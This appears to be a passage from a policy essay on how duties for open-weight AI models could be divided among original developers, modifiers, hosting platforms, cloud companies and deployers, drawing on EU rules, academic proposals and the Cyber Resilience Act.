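Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would still start with the original developer. They propose duties for modifiers as a later step, if voluntary guidance and rules for original developers fail to prevent enough harm. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and at least one of two further conditions applied:

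- The modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- The modifier had other reasons to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk.

Possible reasons under the second condition include a warning from the original developer, much higher scores on tasks relevant to high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest a compute threshold of about 10% of the one for regulating original models, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

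A covered modifier would register with an authority and describe the change. It would then have to either show that the risk was still acceptable, for example because the original developer's safety argument still held, or add new safeguards.

The table applies this proposal to modifications discussed earlier, assuming that "regulated" means subject to the EU's duties for systemic-risk models.

| Modification | Would the modifier be covered? |
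|---|---|
| Someone deliberately removes a systemic-risk model's refusals | Yes, however little compute it took |
| Someone does the same to a lower-tier model | No |
| A company weakens a systemic-risk model's refusals without noticing | Probably not |
| A biotechnology firm fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on private laboratory data | Yes, if it has reason to think the model has become dangerously capable |

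The proposal improves on the Commission's one-third threshold because it covers people who remove safeguards on purpose. Like Hacker and Holweg's risk-based test, it depends on what a change does as well as how much compute it took. But it gives companies a reason not to test their fine-tuned models, because a company that doesn't know the refusals have weakened would have fewer duties than one that tested and found out. Regulators could fix this by also counting changes that a basic before-and-after test would have revealed.

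The number of people and organisations that modify models is the bigger problem. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers are individuals or start-ups, and some use pseudonyms. Williams and colleagues expect that some would abandon their projects if the duties were expensive, while others would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect to be caught.

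They reply that a narrow test would exempt most modifiers. They also found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. This supports waiting before regulating ordinary companies. It doesn't help much with anonymous people who remove a model's refusals, because a regulator would have to find them before it could enforce anything.

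### The hosting platform and the cloud company

Even someone who modifies a model anonymously needs somewhere to publish it, and most people who want to run a very large model must rent the hardware. This is the argument for putting duties on platforms such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, and on cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining places to check who users are and monitor what they do.

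In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the US government can still use export controls after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places users can't easily avoid. Anthropic was a chokepoint for its own models in June, but no single company is one once a model's weights are public.

Platforms differ in how much they can monitor. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which grew out of a workshop held by Partnership on AI and GitHub, distinguishes sites that share files from sites that also run models for users. GitHub shares files, the image-model site Civitai runs models, and Hugging Face does both. A site that runs a model can monitor requests much as a closed provider does. A site that only shares files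 can see what the publisher uploaded and how often people download it, but not what they do with it.

Srikumar and colleagues show how the work could be divided in the case of fake sexual images of real people:

| Party | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Screen the training data and add content filters |
| Modifier | Add content filters |
| Hosting platform | Enforce its rules against models built for this purpose |
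| Application developer | Detect such images and let users report them |
| Social network | Limit the spread of the images |

The platform's job here is fairly easy, because people who build a model for this purpose often advertise it. A general-purpose model that no longer refuses harmful requests is harder to judge from its description.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that platforms can still slow the spread of a published model by stopping downloads, and that a developer can offer a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. Methods that trace an altered model to its original could let platforms spot altered copies of a model they had already removed. The Institute expects the main obstacle to be getting platforms to build these methods into their systems.

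MacCarthy goes further and wants the US to ban models that fail a safety review, enforcing the ban through the platforms and cloud companies. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would depend on where a model came from, so it would cover a harmless Chinese model but not an American one without safeguards.

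#### Controls built into chips

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes putting some controls in the hardware. A chip could produce a verifiable record of the work it has done, known as attestation. An authority could then check large training runs and limit how much computing people do without such a record.

This could help to detect a secret training run on thousands of chips, but not a small fine-tune. The 5,400-example fine-tune of Apertus estimated earlier takes about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed for Mistral Large 4, that is

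(1.1 × 10^18) / (7.5 × 10^14) ≈ 1,500 seconds

or about 24 minutes on one chip. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop a great deal of ordinary work. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack the necessary features and that such monitoring raises civil liberties concerns.

#### Copies outside the platforms

People can get around platform controls by uploading a model elsewhere, sharing it privately or running a small one at home. Gomes warns that restrictions may therefore push people to places that nobody can monitor.

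The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how many would seek out a banned model.

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still get them, and that banning dangerous models would make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. He concedes that the US would need other countries, especially China, to cooperate. His reply is strongest for models as large as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home.

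Strict liability for platforms would also have a drawback that he doesn't discuss. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, far too many to test individually. A platform that had to pay for any harm caused by the models it hosted would probably remove any that looked doubtful, and small publishers without lawyers would find it hardest to object. Platforms could much more easily meet a duty to act on credible reports.

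### The deployer

The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and only the party using it knows which. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that a model usually lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a dangerous link. The email may be an ordinary request to check an account. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never processes. A developer could prevent such misuse only by training the model to refuse to write any emails.

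The EU's rules for high-risk systems and its new product liability rules partly follow this logic, because both focus on the finished product.

Narayanan and Kapoor want others to share responsibility with deployers. They would put most of the defence where an attack arrives, such as in the email scanners that catch phishing messages. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs because developers profit from the good uses, but they admit that nobody yet has a good way to allocate legal liability.

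A criminal who runs a model at home is its only user and won't follow a deployer's duties. If the model can build a working attack on a hospital's software, no employer or other business is there to stop the criminal from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions to their rule, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. For biological weapons, they argued in 2024 that the information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part.

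Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. Refusals still block legitimate security work, and email scanners and software updates protect people whichever model the attacker uses. But the case for relying on defences outside the model is weaker now that open models can turn published security fixes into attacks faster than users install them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society.

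A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. Filtering virology out of the training data works regardless of who later asks about it. No comparable filter could remove phishing without also removing the model's ability to write a normal email.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

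Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls. Slater's example is a California law on children's ages, which required operating system makers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many volunteer-run versions of the free operating system Linux have no central accounts. Legislators revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

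The exemption did little to weaken the law because Apple and Microsoft could still carry out the checks for most users. For an altered open-weight model, there may be no large company left to carry them out.

The principle fits an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and others published on 24 July 2026. It began with 32 signatories, and Slater later counted more than 250. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They opposed a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

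Many of the signatories would lose business under a ban, since Nvidia sells the chips, Hugging Face hosts the files and Meta publishes models, but they could still be right about defenders. If developers can't control a model after release, as the signatories concede, it is unreasonable to make them monitor every copy. It is also more important for them to test the model before release, because they know they will lose control of it afterward.

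#### When nobody has both

Suppose a laboratory tests an open model and publishes it. A pseudonymous user trains away its refusals. A second user combines the result with a coding model and uploads a compressed copy to another site. Someone downloads that copy and uses it to damage a water company's computers.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How it trained and tested the original | The model before release |
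| First modifier | That the refusals are gone | Its own upload |
| Second modifier | Perhaps only that the combined model codes well | Its own upload |
| Hosting site | The files and their description | Downloads from its own site |
| Attacker | The plan | The copy used in the attack |

At the time of the attack, only the attacker has enough knowledge and control to stop it. Everyone else can truthfully say they lacked one or the other. A strict version of the principle therefore adds nothing to the law, which already punishes attacks like this.

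The principle becomes more useful if it covers what each party knew and controlled when it made its decision. The laboratory could have examined what others might turn the model into. The first modifier knew that it was removing a safeguard, and the hosting site could have acted once someone reported the file. But the second modifier can still plead ignorance if only actual knowledge counts, so a fair rule would also count what it could have learned from a simple test.

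Narayanan and Kapoor mention another principle, the least-cost avoider, which assigns the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The principle doesn't require anyone to have both knowledge and control. However, the cheapest measure may not prevent much. The hosting site can delete a file for almost nothing, but the attacker may already have a copy. Filtering the original training data costs far more and might protect against every later version. A regulator would have to compare each measure's price and how much harm it prevents, and for rare attacks it would mostly be guessing.

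### Open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already divides similar duties for ordinary software. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep digital products secure. As Slater notes, the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation other than the manufacturer, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use.

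Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain serious problems, depending on their role in developing the software. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. The company that builds the software into a commercial product has the heavier duties. It must choose components carefully, including free ones, and report any flaw it finds in a component to the people who maintain it.

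A similar arrangement would suit a project like Apertus, in which public institutions publish and maintain a model for others to build on. The institutions would have to keep a channel for reports, investigate those reports and warn users. The small firm in Porto would answer for its hiring tool and would also have to tell the Apertus team about any bias it found in the base model. Z.ai and Mistral sell services based on their models, so they would look more like manufacturers than stewards.

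The comparison with security updates works less well for deliberate misuse. Companies install those updates because the flaws put them at risk, but someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want them back. Even a company that wants the fix may hesitate to install a corrected model. A software update usually changes little beyond the flaw it fixes, but a retrained model may also rank job applicants differently, so the firm in Porto would have to test its tool again.
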